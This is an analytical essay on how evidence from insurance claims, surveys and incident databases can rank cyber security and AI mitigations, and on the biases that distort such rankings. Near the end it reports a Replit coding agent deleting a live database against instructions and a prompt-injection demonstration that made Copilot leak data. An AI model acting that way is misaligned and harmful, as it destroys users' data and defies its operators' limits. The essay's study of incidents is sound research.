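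The press release on the company's website ranks response planning fifth, behind network hardening, endpoint detection and response (EDR, the newer form of endpoint security), monitoring, and staff training. The copy that Marsh McLennan sent out through Business Wire leaves out hardening and ranks response planning fourth. Fifth is probably right, since Marsh McLennan's later copy for the Canadian insurance press also gives that rank.

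The 2023 and 2025 rankings partly agree. Hardening is first in both, and endpoint security, monitoring and training follow in the same relative order. Managing administrator rights was second in 2023, but neither it nor patching is in the 2025 top five. Response planning can't be compared between the two years because the 2023 study excluded it.

Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* points out that the two studies can't really be compared directly. Marsh McLennan updates the questions as threats evolve, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*. The share of firms with a target for patching high-severity flaws rose from 24% to 89% in two years, which is hard to believe unless the question changed, perhaps from a target of seven days to a target of any length.

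The differences between firms also look much smaller in 2025. A 13% lower likelihood corresponds to a signal strength of 1.15, far below the lowest value in the 2023 top ten, which was 1.56. For EDR, each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered was associated with a 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If these falls compound, going from no coverage to full coverage corresponds to a signal strength of about 1.5, compared with 2.23 for endpoint security in 2023. The gap between firms may have narrowed, or the analysts may have changed their method.

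According to Marsh McLennan, planning for the aftermath of a breach can help prevent one because rehearsals expose weaknesses, which firms then fix. That is plausible, and a prepared firm may also contain an intrusion before it becomes serious enough to count as a material event. But firms that can spare the time for rehearsals probably have better security in general, and we can't use the 13% figure to distinguish between these explanations.

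The 2025 results on how firms use their controls are more informative, because asking whether firms have a control reveals little when nearly all of them do. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 90% to 100% of organisations now have multi-factor authentication (MFA), and that those with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker kinds. Firms that set EDR to block attacks also did better, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), and for staff training, realistic and up-to-date content mattered more than the number of sessions.

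### Eighteen studies together

In their 2024 review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour looked for findings that hold up across many datasets. They accepted only studies that linked controls in real organisations to outcomes that matter to the whole organisation, such as insurance claims. Eighteen studies qualified, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They took 128 variables from these studies, each with a figure for how strongly it was related to incidents or their cost.

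The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour could not average the figures. They grouped similar variables and checked which ones repeatedly ranked near the top. Managing the attack surface came first, and patching speed came second. The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to get in through, such as connections a company leaves open to the internet.

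The evidence for ranking hardening first combines findings about hardening, such as closing unused connections, with findings about company size. The largest figure for hardening comes from the Marsh McLennan study, and another study found that large American companies with more open connections showed more signs of compromise. The evidence on size comes from a study of web hosting companies, in which the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Companies can't be expected to reduce their customer numbers as a security measure, so the finding about size doesn't support ranking hardening above patching.

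Several studies link poor patching to more insurance claims. Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software that its maker no longer patches were 3.69 times as likely. Two other studies used network scans from different security ratings firms, and both found that patching speed was the second-best predictor of claims. These two studies are less independent than they seem, because both were joint projects with Marsh and may well have used many of the same claims.

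The review also concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. For example, almost every organisation installs patches eventually, but they differ in how fast they do it. This conclusion rests partly on inference from which variables ranked highest. A direct test would compare organisations that use a control well with those that use the same control badly, and the 2025 results on EDR coverage and phishing-resistant MFA come closer to that.

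Woods and Seymour both worked for Coalition, a cyber insurer, when they wrote *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, and Woods was also at the University of Edinburgh. Coalition's claims report is one of the 18 studies in the review. The review lists these affiliations, and its main advice, to maintain systems well, doesn't obviously favour an insurer's products. Woods and Seymour warn that companies are unlikely to publish studies showing that their products don't work.

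### Why does MFA protect accounts better than organisations?

The largest contradiction in the review concerns MFA. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that the device-based kind prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet in the Marsh McLennan study of 2023, MFA had the weakest result of any type of control:

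| Where the organisation requires MFA | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical or sensitive data | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

A signal strength of 0.85 means that organisations requiring MFA for administrators had about 18% more events than those that didn't. Marsh McLennan interpreted this as no discernible effect, and it is hard to see how MFA could cause intrusions. But if chance or hidden differences between firms can produce a result of 0.85, they can also produce one of 1.18, so small positive results should be treated with the same suspicion.

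Part of the contradiction arises because the studies count different things. The Microsoft study counted compromised accounts, while the broker counted every kind of cyber event, including those that don't involve a stolen login. A signal strength of 1.44 means 31% fewer events. If 31% of events began with a login that MFA could have protected, a measure that stops 99% of such break-ins would produce almost exactly that reduction, so both numbers could be right.

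*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* offers other explanations. Organisations often introduce MFA unevenly, and an attacker may need only one account without it. Marsh's clients may also be large organisations that attract more skilled attackers, who can get around weaker kinds of MFA, for instance by taking over an employee's phone number.

Confounding could make MFA look more or less protective than it is. The review cites a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so organisations with MFA were probably better prepared in general, which would exaggerate its apparent benefit. But if large organisations are both more likely to require MFA and more likely to be attacked, its benefit would be understated. The published ratios don't show which effect is larger.

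### Insurers that also sell security

Some insurers now publish results for particular products. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, has analysed more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for a year). According to its *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), businesses that ran their own VPN equipment, which lets staff connect to the office network from elsewhere, were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Users of certain Cisco and Citrix VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer one as businesses with no detectable VPN.

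These ratios are as large as the broker's figure for hardening, and At-Bay can check for a VPN by scanning instead of relying on clients' answers. Client size could still account for some of the difference. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), the largest clients had 6.7 times as many claims per policy as those with revenue under $25 million. Large businesses seem more likely to run their own VPN equipment, and At-Bay didn't mention any adjustment for size when it announced the VPN figures.

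The riskiest product can also change within a year. In the second half of 2025, the ransomware group Akira began attacking businesses that used VPN devices from another maker, SonicWall. A SonicWall device was present in 86% of Akira's attacks on At-Bay's clients that year. A business that had replaced its Cisco VPN with a SonicWall one because of the 2024 figures could have been worse off. Reducing exposed remote access was good advice in both years, though, because attackers got in through remote access tools in 80% of ransomware cases in 2024 and 87% in 2025.

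At-Bay also reports that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. We can learn little about how well EDR works from this figure without knowing what share of all At-Bay's clients had such a product. The report doesn't give that share, though At-Bay is in a good position to know it.

The victims that avoided full encryption all had managed detection and response (MDR), in which outside experts watch a company's systems around the clock and step in when they see an attack. This probably helps, because two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, when few companies have staff watching. But At-Bay doesn't report how many victims had MDR and lost their files anyway, so MDR's success rate is unknown.

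At-Bay, which sells its own MDR service, notes that none of its MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025. The strength of this evidence depends on how many customers it had. Suppose an unprotected business had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a claim that year. If the service did nothing, the chance of seeing no claims would be 37% with 1,000 customers and less than 1% with 5,000.

The company also advertises a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" for the service, without defining an incident or saying what the percentage is a share of. Most businesses make no claim in a given year anyway. Coalition's claim rate in 2025 was 1.54%, so more than 98% of its policyholders made no claim, whatever security they had.

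Claims have become more common even as controls have spread. At-Bay's claim frequency rose by 50% between 2021 and 2025. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more security tools and higher spending aren't making businesses safer. The rise in claims can't show this, because attackers may have become more active or skilled, and claims might have risen even faster without the controls.

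Comparing firms that adopt a control with firms that don't may not show whether the control reduces the total number of incidents or only moves them to other firms. For example, a gang might successfully attack ten out of 100 firms every year. If half the firms adopt a control, the gang could switch to attacking ten firms in the other half. The control would look perfect in the comparison, and each firm that adopted it would be better off, but the total number of incidents would be the same.

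### How far the claims data agree with the agency lists

The Australian lists and the two Marsh McLennan rankings overlap, but not neatly:

| Control | Australian lists | Marsh McLennan, 2023 | Marsh McLennan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Top 4 | 2.19 | Outside the top five |
| Limiting administrator rights | Top 4 | 2.92 | Outside the top five |
| Letting only approved programs run | Top 4, first in 2012 | Outside the top ten | Outside the top five |
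| Hardening | Essential Eight, for everyday software | 5.58 | First |
| MFA | Essential Eight | 1.44 | Outside the top five |
| Backups | Essential Eight | Left out | Outside the top five |
| Endpoint security and monitoring | Not in the Essential Eight | 2.23 and 2.19 | Second and third |
| Staff training | 20th of 35 in 2012 | 1.76 | Fourth |

Patching has the most consistent support. It is in the Australian Top 4, it contributed most in the British study of 200 flaws, and it came second in the review of 18 studies. Hardening also does well, although the Australian version is narrower than the one Marsh McLennan asked about. Neither Marsh McLennan ranking shows whether the Top 4 work well as a package, because the company published no result for firms that had all four.

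Australia's top-ranked control in 2012 was to let only approved programs run. It has almost no support from claims data, but there is hardly any evidence against it either. Woods and Seymour don't report a result for it. They point out that researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and a scan from outside a network can't detect this control.

The lists may disagree about training because they cover different incidents. The Australian list of 2012 dealt with spies stealing information from government networks. Insurers also pay for fraud, which made up 30% of At-Bay's claims in 2025 and usually began with an email. Patching does not prevent that kind of loss, but an employee who recognises a fake invoice can.

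Backups are harder to judge from claims because they reduce the damage from an incident, not the chance of having one. One study in the review found that ransomware victims with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as those without. But 65% of victims that could recover their data paid, compared with 84% of those that could not. A questionnaire that records only whether a company has backups would not show that difference.

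## Which biases in incident and claims data can distort a ranking?

A comparison of firms with and without a control is fair only if the control came before the incidents, and often it came afterwards. Suppose none of 1,000 firms has a certain control at the start of a year. During the year, 100 of them suffer an incident and 50 of those then buy the control, as do 90 of the other 900. In a December survey, 36% of the firms with the control would report an incident, compared with 6% of those without it, even though no firm had the control when its incident occurred. This reverse causation pushes a control down the ranking, and it most affects controls that firms tend to buy after an incident.

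### Six basic controls in Israel

Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this problem with unusually good data in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. In 2020 and 2021 the Israeli government sent a compulsory survey to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, and 2,020 answered. The researchers analysed the 993 that knew of a cyber security directive the government had issued in June 2017. On average these firms had 15 of the 20 controls on the questionnaire, and 46% had handled an attack in the previous 12 months.

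In the initial analysis, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident, even after adjustment for size, industry and internet use. The survey didn't record when firms adopted their controls, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to have controls but affects incidents only through those controls. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive. Firms that followed guidance from 2017 probably had their controls in place before the incidents in the survey, which happened in 2019 at the earliest.

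Firms that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six of the controls the researchers considered basic: a password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The published results imply that these firms were also about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have had an incident. If the directive reduced incidents only by getting firms to adopt the six controls, then having all six lowers the risk by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue and do a lot of business online, having all six lowers the modelled risk from 80% to 42%.

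The sign has reversed, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5 (p = 0.09). The estimate also depends on how the researchers count controls. Firms with all six basic controls averaged 18 of the 20 controls, and the others averaged 13. When Gandal and colleagues used the number of controls instead, going from 13 to 18 lowered the risk for such firms by 23 points, from 81% to 58%. An earlier version, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), used four basic controls and reported a 48-point fall, from 69% to 21%.

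The instrument itself is open to doubt. The directive is more than 140 pages long, and the researchers treat a firm's claim to have implemented it as a sign of vigilance, not of literal compliance. But a vigilant firm probably also configures its systems better and reacts faster to warnings, and the division credits all of that to the six controls. The raw incident rates show the difficulty:

| | Implemented the directive | Did not fully implement it |
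|---|---|---|
| All six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

The researchers attribute the gap between 47% and 65% to timing, because firms that ignored the directive may have bought their controls after an attack. Vigilance could explain the same gap. Other biases could make the controls look weaker than they are. Some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident. The survey also counts failed attempts as incidents, and a vigilant firm is more likely to notice them. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm.

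The study couldn't rank individual controls with this method, because one instrument yields one estimate, here for the whole package. Ranking six controls would take at least six instruments, such as six campaigns that each promoted a different control. Asking AI deployers when each one introduced a control, such as human review, and counting only later incidents would be much easier. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals that separated early investment from investment after a breach, and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

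### Large firms and small firms

A control can look harmful even when every firm adopted it in good time. Take 500 large firms and 500 small ones. The control halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% in large firms and from 4% to 2% in small ones, but 80% of the large firms have it and only 20% of the small ones:

| | Incidents with the control | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 40 in 400 (10%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |
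| Small firms | 2 in 100 (2%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| All firms | 42 in 500 (8.4%) | 36 in 500 (7.2%) |

In the bottom row, the control appears to raise risk by 17% even though it actually halves it, because most of the firms that have it are large and attackers target large firms more often. If a second control cut risk by only 10% but was equally common in large and small firms, the data would reflect its true effect, and it would rank above the first.

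The remedy is to compare similar firms. Within each size row, the risk ratio is 0.5. If all 1,000 firms had the control there would be 60 incidents, compared with 120 if none had it. This works only for differences that someone has recorded, and size is easier to record than competence. Well-run firms tend to have more controls and, for other reasons, fewer incidents, which raises controls in the ranking. Controls rank too low when the firms that use them are attractive targets. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* gives the example of financial firms, which invest in the top controls and still suffer many incidents because attackers single them out.

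### Threat, exposure and security

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, offer a causal model that covers these problems together. Harm depends on three things that nobody can observe directly: threat, or how hard attackers try; exposure, or how much there is to attack; and security, or how good the defences are. Researchers see only indicators of each, such as revenue for exposure and patching speed for security.

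If a study leaves out threat and exposure, their effects can be mistaken for effects of security. A bank that expects attacks spends more on defence and also suffers more attacks, so the spending seems to cause them. Woods and Böhme show that even installing updates can appear to go with more compromise. One possible reason is that a computer with more programs needs more updates and also gives an attacker more ways in. In studies that account for threat and exposure, security explains part of the difference in compromise rates, especially when the studies use several indicators of security.

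The 2024 review reports that in one of the two Marsh studies that placed patching speed second, the best predictor of claims was the ratings firm BitSight's overall security score. Insurers can use that score to set prices, but it is hard to use for ranking mitigations, because a firm can't adopt a score as a safeguard and the score doesn't show which of its components prevent intrusions.

The remaining biases also fit the model. Claims reflect only some of the harm, and questionnaires and forensic reports are imperfect measures of security.

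### Which incidents reach an insurer

Claims data cover only firms that sought insurance and were accepted. Suppose half of all firms are careful and half careless, and a control halves the risk of a claim for both. Careful firms have a 2% risk with the control and 4% without it, and careless firms have 5% and 10%. An insurer accepts every firm that has the control, but only careful firms among those that lack it. Among the firms it insures, 3.5% of those with the control and 4% of those without it will make claims. The control then appears to cut the risk by only an eighth, even though it halves the risk for every firm. Strict underwriting therefore lowers the ranking of the controls that insurers insist on.

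Deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, can bias a ranking in the opposite direction. If ransomware costs firms with good backups $20,000 and firms without them $200,000, and the deductible is $50,000, only the second group will claim. Backups then seem to prevent attacks, when they only reduce the losses. In Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition describes a related case in which a customer clicks on a phishing link, contains the infection and never files a claim. Exclusions remove whole types of loss from the data, so a control that prevents only excluded losses appears to have no benefit.

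Delays in reporting claims can make a newly adopted control look more effective than it is. Suppose 10% of firms have an incident every year, and many firms adopt a control at the start of the second year. If only 60% of that year's claims have arrived when the analyst counts them, the rate appears to fall from 10% to 6%. The analyst should compare adopters and non-adopters within the same year, counting both groups' claims after the same number of months.

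The mix of claims can also distort a ranking. Woods estimates that fraudulent transfers make up about 60% of Coalition's incidents, compromised business email 20% and ransomware 20%. A ranking by number of claims would favour controls against email fraud. Ransomware causes the most severe losses, however, so a ranking by money lost might look quite different.

A compulsory survey like the Israeli one avoids most of this selection, because it includes uninsured firms and losses too small to claim for. Where only claims data exist, an insurer could ask a sample of its policyholders about losses they never reported.

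### When approval seems to prevent harm

Selection can also make an AI mitigation appear to have an effect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of problems with AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools. In 336 of these records, a generative AI system itself acted. Among those, actual harm occurred in 54% of records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of records about systems that need a person's approval before they act. Selection could contribute to this difference, so it doesn't show that human approval prevents most of the harm.

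Only two of the records about approval-based systems describe attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems. The other approval-based records came from researchers who had found a weakness or demonstrated an attack. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and failures involved harm, but only 5 of the 285 from researchers did. The 8% therefore mostly reflects where the records came from.

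Approval may still help, but to find out, an analyst would have to compare systems whose problems surfaced in the same way, and two records are far too few. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. News-based AI databases have a similar problem because journalists choose which failures to cover.

### What firms say they have

Most information about internal controls comes from questionnaires, and a firm that wants cheaper insurance has a reason to report a control it lacks. Suppose 500 firms have a control and a 5% risk of an incident, and 500 lack it and have a 10% risk. If 150 of the firms without the control report having it, the incident rate is 6.2% among firms that report the control and 10% among those that don't. The control then seems to cut the risk by 38%, although it actually halves it.

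This error has less effect on the results for controls that an insurer can check by scanning a firm's network from outside. Such a control may therefore outrank an equally good one that the insurer has to ask the firm about.

Checking only the firms that had incidents can distort the results more than checking none. In the same example, 40 of the firms that answered yes have an incident, and 15 of those 40 don't have the control. If investigators correct those 15 records but nobody inspects the firms without incidents, the incident rates become 3.9% with the control and 13.7% without it, so the control seems to cut the risk by 71%. An analyst should either use the answers that firms gave before any incident or inspect a random sample of firms with and without incidents.

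### What lawyers keep out of writing

After a serious intrusion, investigators usually know which control was missing, but in the United States they often don't write it down. People who sue a company can demand its documents, and a report that recommends better patching suggests the company was negligent before. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people involved in responding to cyber incidents, including 28 lawyers and 20 technical investigators.

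Most of the lawyers therefore discouraged formal reports, and most preferred investigators to give recommendations orally or in slides. One lawyer had written reports in about 75% of cases before a court ruling on a breach at the bank Capital One, and in fewer than 25% afterward. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the statement that a server was vulnerable. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims.

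The gaps are unlikely to be random, because the most damaging fact for a company is that it lacked an obvious protection. Suppose half of all firms patch quickly, and that of 100 victims, 40 patched quickly and 60 slowly. The true risk ratio for quick patching is (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If lawyers keep 40 of the 60 slow patchers out of the files, but only 10 of the 40 quick ones, the files will contain 20 slow patchers and 30 quick ones. The ratio becomes 1.5, which makes quick patching look harmful.

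The interviewees disagreed about how much this hinders learning. Many of the lawyers thought that a company is just as likely to follow oral advice, and some interviewees said investigators' recommendations were obvious or a sales pitch. That may be true for the victim, but an analyst comparing hundreds of cases can't use advice given over the phone. When insurers can get written findings, they can learn about causes that a count of claims would not reveal. According to Team Cymru, Coalition's forensic reports trace 40% to 60% of break-ins through VPNs, firewalls and similar devices to stolen logins and a failure to enforce MFA.

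Woods and colleagues discuss several remedies. Insurers could ask for written findings in minor cases, since few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits. Lawmakers could protect investigation reports from use in court and, in return, require companies to document and share specific evidence, but this would make it harder for customers to sue a company that had mishandled their data. Governments could also pay for independent investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents. Evidence can be missing in AI cases too. Air Canada, for example, told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

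### Judging a case when the ending is known

Coverage figures avoid some of these problems because they need no comparison group, but they are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The analyst who judges each incident already knows how it ended. This bias raises the coverage figures, probably most for controls with an obvious link to the final mistake.

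The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that accidents rarely have a single cause. Suppose an engine fails during take-off, the pilot reacts too slowly and the plane crashes. An analyst could decide that better maintenance, better training and a clearer warning would each have prevented the crash. After ten such crashes, each measure would have a coverage of 100%.

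The same engine failure on another flight may end safely because the pilot takes the right action in time. The National Research Council suggests studying such flights. If pilots with extra training recover no more often than other pilots, the training's 100% is too high, but we can't learn this from a file that contains only crashes.

Analysts can reduce hindsight bias by writing their rules before they read the cases, judging each case without seeing how it ended, and including cases that ended well. For a chatbot, they could mix harmful conversations with ordinary ones and ask in which of them a reviewer would have stepped in. Using a second judge, as in the British study of 200 software flaws, shows how much the verdicts depend on who is judging, but it doesn't remove hindsight bias, because both judges may share it.

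### Which results anyone sees

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* uses the term "searchlight effect" for researchers' focus on what is easy to measure. Many of its results concern internet-facing equipment, while its results for monitoring come entirely from questionnaires. A control with more studies has more chances to show a consistent benefit, so this effect favours visible controls. The bias isn't entirely misleading, since attackers see the same equipment. A ranking should still list a control without studies as untested rather than place it at the bottom.

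Commercial interests also affect which results get published. If ten companies each test a product that does nothing, about five will find fewer incidents among its users by chance. If only those five publish, the product looks effective. None of the review's industry studies went through academic peer review, and they didn't consistently report how many firms they covered. The usual remedy is to announce the analysis in advance and publish the result for every control tested.

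Old results also become less useful as attackers change their methods. The 2023 Marsh McLennan study, which used incidents from 2020 and 2021, gave firms credit for aiming to patch within a week. According to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*, attackers who exploit new flaws now do so within 24 to 48 hours of publication, so even a 72-hour target is too slow. The ranked controls may also not address new threats. None of the controls in the 2024 review would stop a deepfake of a company's chief executive, because making one doesn't require breaking into the company's network.

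Old data favour defences against the attacks that were common when the data were collected. The review excluded studies published before 2017, which keeps the evidence more relevant but leaves less of it. A ranking can also state the period each result covers, so that readers can judge its age. Some findings stay useful for a long time; patching, for example, has been good advice for decades.

### What pilots' reports are good for

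American aviation has a large incident collection with many of these biases, and it has been useful for almost 50 years. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who report within ten days get limited immunity from penalties, which makes it safer to admit a mistake. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

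NASA doesn't verify the reports, and many events never reach it. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine "distributions or trends". For example, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded many flights rather than because flying became safer.

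NASA also tried to measure rates directly by surveying pilots. The survey supplied a denominator, but according to the National Academies, many of the answers about events and hours flown were implausibly high, and others looked rounded. Flight recorders are more reliable and can cover every flight by a plane with the right equipment, though they don't record what the pilot intended. A deployer's complete chat logs could provide a similar denominator for a chatbot.

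The FAA considers the voluntary reports potentially "very effective" for finding hazards, and NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. Another alert concerned a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait to land, which turned in one direction on the pilots' chart and the other on the controllers' chart. The FAA could arrange a correction without knowing how many pilots had flown it the wrong way.

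## What do AI incident databases record today?

Public AI incident databases depend mostly on journalists, whereas aviation safety records come mostly from people who were on the flight or specialists who investigated it afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board's database, for example, publishes the results of extensive investigations by expert teams (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Entries in AI databases usually describe the harm, the victims and the system involved. Few describe the mitigations that were in place, and no database systematically records how many people used the system without being harmed.

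### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to send in reports, mostly news articles. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors come across an article about an AI failure and pass it on, though some use keyword alerts or run searches.

Human editors decide whether a submission describes an incident and whether that incident is already in the database. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that could help editors match new reports to old incidents, which they do by hand. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The AIID entry lists 24 Amazon workers as hospitalized, and an attached news report gives 54 as the number needing treatment.

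Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that nearly every entry in the database has a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the system involved. They reported that the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

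AIID's editors often struggle to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued for years as families went into debt and lost their children to foster care. AIID counts the whole scandal as one incident. The paper also cites an entry about a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, as an example of how news reports often group such crashes without giving details of each one.

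Some harms are visible only across a whole population. One AIID entry describes YouTube recommending videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, although it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. If an analyst gives every entry equal weight, that case, the Dutch scandal and a single wrong answer about an airfare each count as one incident.

### The OECD's automated monitor

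The OECD collects incidents with software. Its news supplier, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events", of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
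2. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model reads three of the articles and writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.
4. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The published procedure does not include human review of entries. The software writes each summary when it adds the event, usually within days of the first news report. If an investigator finds the cause six months later, an article reporting the finding will probably become a separate entry.

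By mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. Many of the hazards are nothing like near misses. Recent examples include a bank chief's warning about job losses, a debate about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin, and a security forum in Beijing where experts called for talks between the United States and China.

The grouping also sometimes splits one event across entries or combines unrelated events in one entry. Two entries dated 10 and 11 September seem to describe the same announcement by Anthropic about misuse of its models. Another entry combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against the company.

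### Why 9,218 and 1,460 can't be compared

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The combined OECD total is about ten times as large, but this doesn't mean that AIID misses nine out of ten incidents.

AIID counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage can create a new entry. A chatbot-related death, for example, might get one entry when it happens, another when the family sues, and a third when the company settles. Some OECD entries describe a general pattern, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice, rather than a particular event.

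Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold and the cleaned count threefold, but neither is a good measure of how often chatbots respond badly.

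Adding the two databases together would make matters worse, because they probably draw on many of the same news stories.

### Controversies, attacks and agents

The AIAAIC repository, which covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also relies on human curators and accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues report that its definition of an incident requires a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. AIAAIC is broader than AIID in that it includes controversies and automated systems that may not use AI.

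MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue of cyber attacks, runs a confidential scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. Organisations submit reports, and participants receive them with identifying details removed. These could describe safeguards that companies wouldn't discuss with a journalist, but outsiders can't inspect or count the reports.

Few companies share incident records openly. AIID's founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would build a network of linked databases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years this has not happened as planned. Companies hold back partly because they fear lawsuits, as they do with written reports on cyber intrusions. McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting records of AI security incidents, because they have long coordinated security data and would meet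 less political resistance.

The Agent Incident Registry, which covers AI agents, comes closest to recording the information needed to rank mitigations. For the September 2026 version, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each supported by a source and an exact quotation.

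The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything, and the registry counts this as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

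It also has fields for the guardrails in place and whether the agent or attacker got past them. In 390 of the 487 records, however, the sources don't report how the guardrails performed. The failure rate in the other 97 would overstate how often guardrails fail, because people seldom report guardrails that work.

### What the taxonomies classify

Several research groups have developed taxonomies, or systems of categories, for AI incidents. The four best known answer different questions:

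| Taxonomy | What it classifies | AIID incidents classified |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm, from a Georgetown University research centre | Whether the harm is tangible and whether it has already occurred | 214 of more than 750, by people |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed | 188 of more than 750, by people |
| MIT causal | Whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment | All, by a language model |
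| MIT domain | The type of risk, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains | All, by a language model |

Sidhu and colleagues write that none of the taxonomies has full coverage of AIID. That is true of human coding, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to apply both of its taxonomies to every incident. Its AI Incident Tracker collects no incidents of its own. It takes AIID's reports and adds classifications, and it covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

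GMF is the most useful of the four for choosing mitigations because it covers technical causes. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and quote the text that supports it. For the Air Canada chatbot, they could at most mark the technology as "potential", because the airline never disclosed whether it used a language model. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls GMF annotation "time consuming and speculative", which helps explain why it covers so few incidents.

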